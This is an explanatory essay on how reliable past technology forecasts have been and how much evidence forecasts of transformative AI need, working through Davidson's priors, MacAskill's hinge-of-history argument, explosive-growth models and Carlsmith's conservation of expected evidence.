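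Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) cites their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They might have meant something weaker, but they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept bets at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from about 17% to 83%, so they should have given every innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

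This confidence does badly on the logarithmic score. Because 45% of the list came true, giving every item 90% scores −1.31 on average, much worse than the −0.69 for "I don't know" (50% on every item). Dismissing the whole list at 1% would have scored even worse, at −2.08.

This doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim, because few people in 1967 would have laughed at business computers. Kahn and Wiener's list includes both strange and obvious items, and the share of its strange items that came true could be much lower than 45%. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely they thought each innovation was. Without such a baseline, a hit rate may reflect the difficulty of the list more than the forecasters' skill.

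In Albright's results, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. If so, a forecast about AI might deserve more credit than one about hibernation. But Simon, Good and Moravec were also making forecasts about computers, and the hardware trend that helped Moravec predict the speed of machines misled him about their intelligence.

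*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' published predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Technical expertise improved accuracy little, if at all.

That result counts against the idea that "nothing much will change" is the safe forecast, but it has limits. People rarely publish a prediction that something will stay the same unless change is already a serious possibility, so Wise's sample leaves out the many predictions of no change that were too obvious to publish. There may also be a real difference that was too small to be statistically significant.

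### A dispute over the grades

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to find forecasters who were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade their predictions. Arb searched only their non-fiction, covering about a third of it, and graded each prediction about technology as right, wrong, or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

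| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the figures that leave out ambiguous cases and calls the overall record "fine". He considers Asimov's record impressive because the correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky thinks Heinlein's record looks bad, partly because some of the correct predictions were as safe as saying that nobody would invent time travel.

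Stricter graders count near misses as misses, which lowers the combined hit rate from 44% to 37%. They also object to what counted as a prediction. One passage that Arb marked as right is mostly a question about whether computers might make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. Vague statements are easier to get right than a claim that a named technology will reach a stated level by a stated year, so the 44% may be a poor guide to how often such specific forecasts come true.

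The inventor Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. Supporters have said he was right 86% of the time, while one strict grader, taking the predictions on a published list as written, found that about 7% came true. Karnofsky relies on volunteers' assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Ratings of true and false were about equal for the 2009 predictions, but false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. These figures are also uncertain because they add up individual votes, and volunteers could skip predictions.

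Graders can also be too harsh. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, so the grade makes sense only if "space travel" meant something more ambitious. In Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a language model graded an Asimov article under similar rules and gave the same score as Arb's graders for seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

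Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts should do better than Asimov's offhand remarks, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and practised giving calibrated probabilities. His critics answer that these methods help only if the numbers come from real knowledge of the subject. If a long report depends mainly on one guessed quantity, its conclusion is no more reliable than the guess. Moravec's forecast supports the critics, since he estimated computing power carefully but had little evidence for the rest.

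Karnofsky's argument is stronger when he separates accuracy from confidence. Forecasters like Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, but their forecasts could still have been useful, because an innovation with a 45% chance of arriving can matter a great deal to a plan. The critics are right that "fine" is a generous word for these records. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was more cautious and found it difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, largely because they were too vague to judge.

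### Has AI always been overhyped?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as likely in the medium term, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. Many people dismiss AI forecasts because they believe, contrary to this history, that researchers have announced human-level AI every few years since the 1950s.

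A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. One was saving the computer company DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A search for individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two of them by Moravec. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues against raising expectations too high.

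Even in the first period, the field was more divided than its famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer. The first group was clearly wrong, while the largest and most cautious group was right that it would take more than 50 years.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, concludes from this history that it isn't fair to describe current forecasts as the latest of many failed waves. The evidence supports this conclusion, although he had an interest in it, because he was arguing for the importance of AI and was co-chief executive of the organisation that published Muehlhauser's study. There was only one large wave of premature forecasts about human-level AI, and a hit rate can't be estimated from one wave. That wave does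 show that leading researchers can be decades too early in their forecasts about their own field.

Some of the sceptics of the 1960s were right for good reasons. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the time would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser considers the critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that tasks like recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. The neural networks that later succeeded broadly fit this description.

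Other sceptics reached the same conclusion with worse arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why the same theorem would not rule out human intelligence. Dreyfus, by contrast, had identified what the methods lacked, so a reader could have used the critique to tell when AI had changed enough to deserve a fresh look. Counting only whether the doubters were right would hide this difference. Someone who said only "that's absurd" in 1965 would have been just as correct as Dreyfus, but would have given readers no way to tell when to stop believing it.

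### How large a discount?

Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 10% chance, based on something other than how strange it sounds. Suppose also that 60% of true forecasts of this kind sound absurd when people first hear them, and 90% of false ones do. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, and the calculation is

**1/9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.074, a probability of about 7%**

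The feeling of absurdity is evidence here, and it lowers the probability by roughly a third. To bring the same forecast down from 10% to 1%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 0.09. If 90% of false forecasts sound absurd, that means only about 8% of true ones could. Someone who cuts the forecast to 1% because it sounds absurd is therefore assuming that major changes hardly ever sound absurd in advance. Flight and atomic energy make that assumption hard to take for granted, although two cases can't establish a rate.

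Arb's grades provide real data for a rough check. The graders marked some predictions as "difficult" because they went beyond the trends of the time or had no trend behind them. Of these, 25 came true and 37 did not, compared with 146 and 181 of the rest. Difficult predictions therefore made up 14.6% of the true ones and 17.0% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.86. Learning that a prediction was difficult would lower a 10% probability of it coming true to about 9%.

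This is a weak test. The graders had to judge decades later whether a prediction departed from conventional wisdom, and a prediction can do that without sounding absurd. The researchers had also left out any idea they found ridiculous. The result depends on Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong. Without him, the ratio rises to 1.33, and the bolder predictions did slightly better than the others. The data fit a small discount or none, and don't support a discount of ten times or more.

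The record justifies more doubt about when a technology will arrive than about whether it is possible. Drawing on many past predictions but no systematic survey, *Futurism's Track Record* tentatively concludes that informed opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become feasible. Futurists were far more accurate about feasibility but often expected things too soon, as Good, Simon and Moravec all did. If someone forecasts that AI will reach some threshold by 2028, this history is a reason to move some of the probability to later years, but not much of it to "never".

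Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. A reader could therefore reasonably accept a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do while giving much less weight to its predictions about which jobs, governments or countries will fare best.

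## How high a burden of proof should a forecast of rapid change carry?

The record of past forecasts supports only a small discount for claims that sound absurd, but a reader may have a better reason for disbelief. Karnofsky suggested in 2021 that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple view of the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. When a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, the listener thinks of all the start-ups that never came close. When someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener remembers that it has lasted for centuries. Such views are often oversimplified, but they are relevant, and each gives a starting probability. The founder can then explain what makes this company different, and both sides can ask whether the difference is large enough to justify the claim.

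Karnofsky was defending his own forecasts of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures are now dated, but he tested them against objections that people still raise, based on how few centuries can be special, how long AI researchers have been trying, and how steadily the economy grows.

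### Most centuries are not the most important one

Karnofsky put a 15–30% chance on this being the most important century in one sense or another, because AI might determine what kind of civilisation follows. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. Only one can be the most important, so the chance for a century picked at random is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

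MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, applies a stricter version of the argument to people. He measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, say, the top million. With no other information, a person's chance of being in the top million is a million divided by the total number of people, just as a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. If there are 100 trillion people to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

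Strong evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who deals out the pack can be confident of the order they see. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is more like dealing the pack in perfect order, suit by suit, which should make the dealer suspect that nobody shuffled it. People who conclude that they are among the most influential ever should likewise suspect their own reasoning, because they see current events more vividly than past or future ones, and those who want action on a risk have a motive to find it large.

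The possibility that a persuasive argument is wrong limits how much it can prove. Suppose careful people talk themselves into a false claim of this kind one time in a hundred. Being persuaded then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, however good the argument seems. That can raise a prior of 5% to 84%, but a prior of 1 in 100 million only to 1 in a million. MacAskill calculates that getting from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a ratio of about 10 million. He notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a ratio of around 3.

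Karnofsky replies that our century is unusual even without considering AI. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. If it has a 10% chance of launching a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, each of those 100 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. Karnofsky admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate, so the details of AI have to account for the difference.

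MacAskill also accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of growth at 2% a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times the output of today's entire economy. He concludes that the most influential people could easily be ones who live in the next few millennia. But he sees no strong reason to single out people alive now, and he expects later generations to use resources better because they will know more.

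Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence and criticises his arguments. The wording of MacAskill's claim affects the prior. The claim includes a vast future, so it is false by definition if humanity dies out soon. Without that condition, even a 1% chance of extinction within a century raises the prior substantially. If humanity did die out by then, only around 100 billion people would ever have lived, and a person's chance of being among the million most influential would be 1 in 100,000. Multiplying by the 1% chance of extinction gives 1 in 10 million, already ten times MacAskill's prior.

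Most plans do not depend on the hinge claim that people alive today are the most influential who will ever live. Someone can expect AI to transform the economy by 2035 without believing it. The agricultural revolution was followed by an industrial one, and a third transition of that size could be followed by a fourth. MacAskill's prior counts fully against forecasts in which AI fixes the course of all later history, but much less against forecasts of economic changes that would affect, for example, the value of a pension.

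### What decades of failure show

Karnofsky also heard the objection that researchers had tried to build transformative AI for decades without success. Davidson (2021) turned this objection into a calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

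The calculation starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a person knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that the sun rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the proportion of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

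If each year counts as a trial at developing AGI, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance over 16 years is 20%.

Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

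His remedy is to keep the one imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. If *f* is the chance of success in the first year, there are 1/*f* imaginary observations in all. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

**1 / (1/f + n)**

and the chance of failure is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). Multiplying these fractions for the next *k* years gives the chance that every one of them fails. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves

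**(1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + k − 1)**

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's answer. Davidson's central choice is 1/300, so the chance of no AGI between 2020 and 2036 is (300 + 64 − 1)/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

| Chance of success in the first year | Even odds of success within | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 49 years | 12% |
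| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% |

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless because it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. The middle column weakens this objection, because a reader with no opinion about 1956 may still have one about whether a project like AGI should take decades, centuries or millennia, and *f* expresses that opinion. Davidson also compared the rule with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the annual chances agreed to within a factor of two.

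Past failure matters less than the objection suggests. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of success within 16 years was 5.1% in 1956, and 64 years of failure reduced it only to 4.2%. Under Laplace's rule, the same chance fell from 94% to 20%. Decades without AGI are strong evidence against people who expected it quickly, but hardly affect the view of someone who always expected it to take centuries. A person who gave AGI a 0.5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take thousands of years, because the failures alone could not have lowered their estimate that far.

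Davidson chose *f* by looking at several kinds of past case. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successful fields. He conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort, which corresponds to an *f* of 1/300. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He also used the objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic to set an upper limit on *f*. Developments that transform work and society are rare, and on his assumptions their history implies an *f* below 1/130. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

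### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and American research as a whole by 4.3%. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same answer as before. AI research was growing about two and a half times as fast, so the 64 past years count as roughly 159 and the 16 future years as roughly 40. With those numbers, the formula gives about 8%.

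He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. He assumed that the price of computing would fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered spending on the largest system rising from about $4.6 million in 2020 to $100 million or $100 billion. His central estimate on this approach was 15%. Part of the increase comes from giving half the weight to versions that ignore most of the failures because they start counting much later than 1956, once computers were powerful enough for success to be a serious possibility.

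For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave a weight of 30% to each of the three approaches (years, research and computing power) and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. His main estimates were somewhat lower than Karnofsky's forecasts, but close enough for Karnofsky to conclude that the burden of proof was not enormous. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 2022 as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky described rebutting a "giant burden of proof" as the main purpose of such work.

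### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Many forecasts of transformative AI imply that the world economy will soon grow far faster than it ever has. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. An economy growing at 30% doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty at the recent rate of about 3%.

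The recent record makes explosive growth look very unlikely. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every economist thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The curves that best fit their answers put the probability of explosive growth well below 1%. But these economists did not specialize in such long-range forecasts, and the survey had shown them growth rates only for the 20th century, so their answers partly reflect the same steady trend.

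Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to such data. The model predicted that an economic explosion was essentially inevitable, with a median year of 2047. Roodman called this implausible and said that the model fits the stable growth of recent decades poorly. He took the result to suggest that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, which could mean collapse as well as explosion.

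Extrapolating this trend does not give a reliable date for 30% growth. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, roughly a thirteenth as long. If a third had been faster by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% by the 1940s, which it did not.

Davidson has an explanation for why growth did not keep accelerating. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke this feedback loop. AI that could replace human workers, including researchers, would restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

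A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a more accessible account of Roodman's work, argued that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, as an earlier model of world population had, and that there may be no reason to expect the old pattern to return. This is a good objection to extending the curve, but a weaker one to Davidson's explanation, because Davidson specifies what would have to change for it to return. Economists can dispute whether AI will replace people in nearly every task, or whether a few tasks that still need humans will hold everything else back. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson gave at least a 10% chance to AI-driven explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance to growth so slow that by 2100 the economy would double only every 50 years or so.

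The record of economic growth counts most heavily against early dates. Karnofsky said in 2021 that it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. The record is also better evidence about AI's effects than about its abilities, since a company could build a system that outperforms every expert some time before its effects appear in national accounts.

### "Extraordinary evidence" in numbers

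The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much evidence each of these starting points requires:

**likelihood ratio needed = target odds ÷ prior odds**

| Claim and source of the prior | Prior | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential people ever (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 100 million |
| Most important century, out of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
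| Most important century, allowing for how early we are (Karnofsky) | 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Explosive growth by 2100, if the steady trend leaves it a 1% chance | 1% | 11 | 99 |
| AGI by 2036, counting years (Davidson) | 4% | 2.5 | 23 |
| AGI by 2036, all approaches (Davidson) | 8% | 1.3 | 12 |

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is good advice, but here it can mean evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 or of 100 million. The randomised trial in MacAskill's example has a ratio of 3. Three independent results of that strength would multiply to 27, enough to raise the 4% prior above even odds. Raising the hinge claim to 10% would take about 15 such results.

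The ratios multiply like this only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten forecasts that extend the same trend in AI performance are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because if the trend is misleading, all of them are wrong.

### Who chooses the reference class?

The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that people can find a reference class to support either a heavy or a light burden of proof. The method's answers differ by a factor of millions, mostly because the people who set the priors compared the present with different things.

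The method of counting years can decide the result on its own. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions were the only two transformative events in 10,000 years, there was one every 5,000 calendar years on average, and an *f* of 1/5,000 gives a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also assumed two events but weighted years by their technological progress. His upper limit for *f* was 1/130, which gives a chance of up to 7.7%. Similarly, with *f* at 1/100, counting failures from 5000 BCE instead of 1956 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%, but only to 5% if ancient years count for less because technology changed so slowly.

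MacAskill's prior has the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed replacing it with one that gives more weight to early times, because extinction or a permanent takeover would prevent any later turning point. If modern humans have gone 3,000 centuries without such an event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 for the next century. But roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting lives instead of centuries gives about 1 in 20. MacAskill objects that Ord's prior is highly sensitive to the reference class and would have implied that the most influential people very likely lived in the past. He is right about the sensitivity, but his own prior has it too.

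A reader who can't decide between priors can average them. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a prior of 1 in 100 million and 10% to a prior of 1 in 20. The average is 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher prior. A person therefore has to be almost certain of the lower prior to insist on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 million, and the disagreement among philosophers makes such certainty hard to justify.

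Davidson also checked whether his method was too generous by asking what it would predict if applied to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. A prediction of several revolutions per decade would clearly be too high, since nothing like that has happened. He used this to argue that *f* should be below about 1/100, though he put little trust in the exact figure.

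Karnofsky objects more generally to rules such as "never believe that your own cause is hugely important". Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and if they followed such a rule they would reliably conclude that they don't. This objection is not decisive, because a rule that is wrong about one century and right about 999 has a good record. It does succeed against a rule that no realistic evidence could overturn, such as refusing to consider anything that sounds wild. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is different because evidence can still change the answer.

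### A prior that leaves out AI

Davidson deliberately gave his imaginary forecaster no knowledge of what AI systems can do, to find a starting point for people who would then add that knowledge. He warned that the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the AI of 2020 was nowhere near AGI. As a simple correction, he calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

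If we repeat the count of years at the end of 2026, we get 70 failures and ten years left until 2036, and the formula yields 2.6%. It would yield the same figure whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or had begun to do a large share of AI research. Anyone who quotes the 2021 figures today as a reason for doubt or belief is ignoring the evidence that most people on both sides consider most important.

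To update the 2.6% estimate, a reader has to judge how many times more likely the progress since 2020 is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. A ratio of 3 raises the estimate to about 7%, a ratio of 10 raises it to 21%, and a ratio of about 37 raises it to 50%. Someone who starts from Davidson's estimate based on computing power should leave the growth of computing power out of the ratio, because that estimate already includes it.

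The burden is much heavier for forecasts of the next year or two. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which is roughly as capable as Davidson's AGI, will arrive before 2028. A prior based on counting years gives 2027 alone a 1 in 370 chance. Raising that to 35% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and raising it to 65% requires nearly 700. A prior based on research effort roughly halves both ratios. Measurements of AI progress could provide evidence that strong, but only if they would probably have come out very differently if TED-AI were still ten years away.

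## What should you do when you accept an argument but do not feel it?

A reader may work through these calculations, give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and still feel sure that it won't. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) describes spending years in a similar position about "AI doom", meaning an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose aims conflict with human ones. Such a catastrophe is different from the arrival of transformative AI, but most of Carlsmith's reasoning applies to any probability that a person states without quite believing it.

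### A feeling that lagged behind

In 2013 someone at a picnic told Carlsmith about the risk from AI, and he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but they still seemed unreal. He remembers looking out of a bus at farmland and wondering whether he was supposed to think that computers would one day cover it. At the time he took this feeling as a warning about the arguments. He thought that intuition sometimes picks up what explicit reasoning misses, so perhaps he should be more sceptical.

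Carlsmith began to trust the feeling less when he noticed what made it change. He had long expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried a new model in early 2023, part of him was surprised that the technology was real. Around the same time, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had not doubted it, so the paper should hardly have changed his view.

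If Carlsmith's gut skepticism had reflected a real flaw in the argument, events he already expected should not have changed it. He concludes that his gut feeling had failed to reflect information he already had. He compares this with death. People know all their lives that they will die but may not feel it until a doctor shows them a scan, and their earlier lack of feeling was not evidence that they would live forever.

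Carlsmith is describing only his own experience, and he may remember the times when his feelings lagged behind his beliefs more easily than the times when his hesitation was justified. He still thinks that a gap between stated belief and feeling is a reason to stop and wonder. His examples suggest investigating the gap by asking what would close it and how likely that is to happen.

### Today's probability is an average

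Suppose that H is a claim and E is something that may or may not be observed. The probability of H today must satisfy

**P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)**

because H can come true only along with E or without it. Someone who expects to respond to evidence by Bayes' rule should therefore hold a probability today equal to the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example of breaking it is the witch trial, where running away proved a woman's guilt and staying put proved that the devil had detained her.

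Carlsmith applied the rule to GPT-6, which in 2023 was still a hypothetical successor to GPT-4. In his example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today they should say

**0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%**

But the person may not foresee how alarmed they will be. They might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which makes today's estimate 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. Both calculations use the same argument and the same forecast of GPT-6, so they differ only because the person misjudges their own later reaction.

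Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause it would exist by then. These estimates imply that if he were faced with such AI, he would put the risk at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The same check works on timelines. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. They also think it is a coin flip whether AI will pass some milestone next year, such as running a month-long research project without help, and they say that this would move them to 25%. Their probability today should be at least

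**0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 0% = 12.5%**

and even that assumes they would rule out transformative AI by 2030 entirely if AI missed the milestone. If a miss would leave them at 2%, they should be at 13.5% now.

They can repair the inconsistency by raising today's figure to 13.5%. They can also keep the 5% and decide either that the milestone has only about a 13% chance or that passing it would justify moving only to 8%. The rule doesn't show which of these numbers was wrong, but to apply it they have to say what they think about the milestone, which is a narrower question than whether the whole scenario is too fantastical.

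### How much more convinced can someone expect to become?

The averaging rule also limits how often a small probability can grow into a large one. Let *p* be someone's probability today and *q* the chance that it will ever reach *k* times *p*. Imagine that they write down their probability the first time it reaches *kp*, or when the question is settled if it never does. The number they write down must average *p*. With probability *q* it is at least *kp*, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

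**p ≥ q × kp, and therefore q ≤ 1/k**

Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold.

| Probability today | Possible later probability | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1 in 2 |
| 5% | 25% | 1 in 5 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 5 million | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |

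The last row uses a figure for AI doom that Carlsmith attributes to the sceptic David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make methodological sense. Carlsmith imagines a person with this figure who tries GPT-6, finds it impressive and starts to feel that doom has at least a 1% chance. If the model's abilities caused the change, the person should have given such abilities less than a 1 in 50,000 chance before seeing them, which hardly any sceptic did.

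The bound also applies to people who are nearly certain that something will happen. Someone who is 99.99% sure gives the opposite outcome a 0.01% chance, and should see at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

### When growing belief is legitimate

A rational person can sometimes predict which way they will change their mind, as *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains. Conservation of expected evidence concerns the size of a change in confidence as well as its direction, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall.

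*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) describes a forecaster who thought in January 2022 that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. Macron was the favourite, so the next piece of news would probably be good for him. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the average forecast stays at 60% when good news is twice as likely as bad.

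Forecasts for questions with a deadline often fall as the deadline approaches. Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within four years, with the same risk in each year, should be at about 15% after one uneventful year, 11% after two and 5% after three. A forecaster who lowers the figure every year in this way isn't correcting a mistake.

Sceptics should therefore usually expect to become more sceptical as time passes and nothing dramatic happens. Carlsmith asks them whether they do. A sceptic who suspects that each new model will be a little more unsettling than the last may already think transformative AI is more likely than they admit.

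But there is an innocent explanation, which Carlsmith illustrates with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign a mile away will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. They therefore put their risk of death at 8%, but there is an 80% chance that they will reach the one-mile point, see no sign, and raise their estimate to 10%. They can predict that they will probably become more worried, even though the waterfall probably won't kill them.

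Some moderate views about AI have the same structure. A person might think there is an 80% chance that AI will soon do most programming. If it does, they give transformative AI by 2030 a 10% chance, and if it doesn't, no chance, which makes 8% overall. As AI takes over programming, they should raise their estimate from 8% to 10%. Raising it to 50% would require some further surprise, because their original estimate already accounted for AI probably taking over programming.

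The example also depends on the boat's passengers being unable to hear how big the waterfall is until they reach it. If there are early signs of its size, most people who expect a small one should become calmer on the way. Carlsmith thinks AI will probably give some such clues, but it is unclear how early.

### Changing one's mind too much

A person can also change their mind repeatedly without learning much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the right belief would have been. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when the person is certain.

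For someone who updates properly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose that *p* is about to change to some *q*, which must average *p*. The average squared change is then the average of *q*² minus *p*². Uncertainty falls from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*², and since *q* averages *p*, the average fall is also the average of *q*² minus *p*². Adding up every step until the question is settled and no uncertainty remains gives

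**expected total movement = p(1 − p)**

where *p* is the starting probability. While the question is still open, expected movement so far can't exceed this amount.

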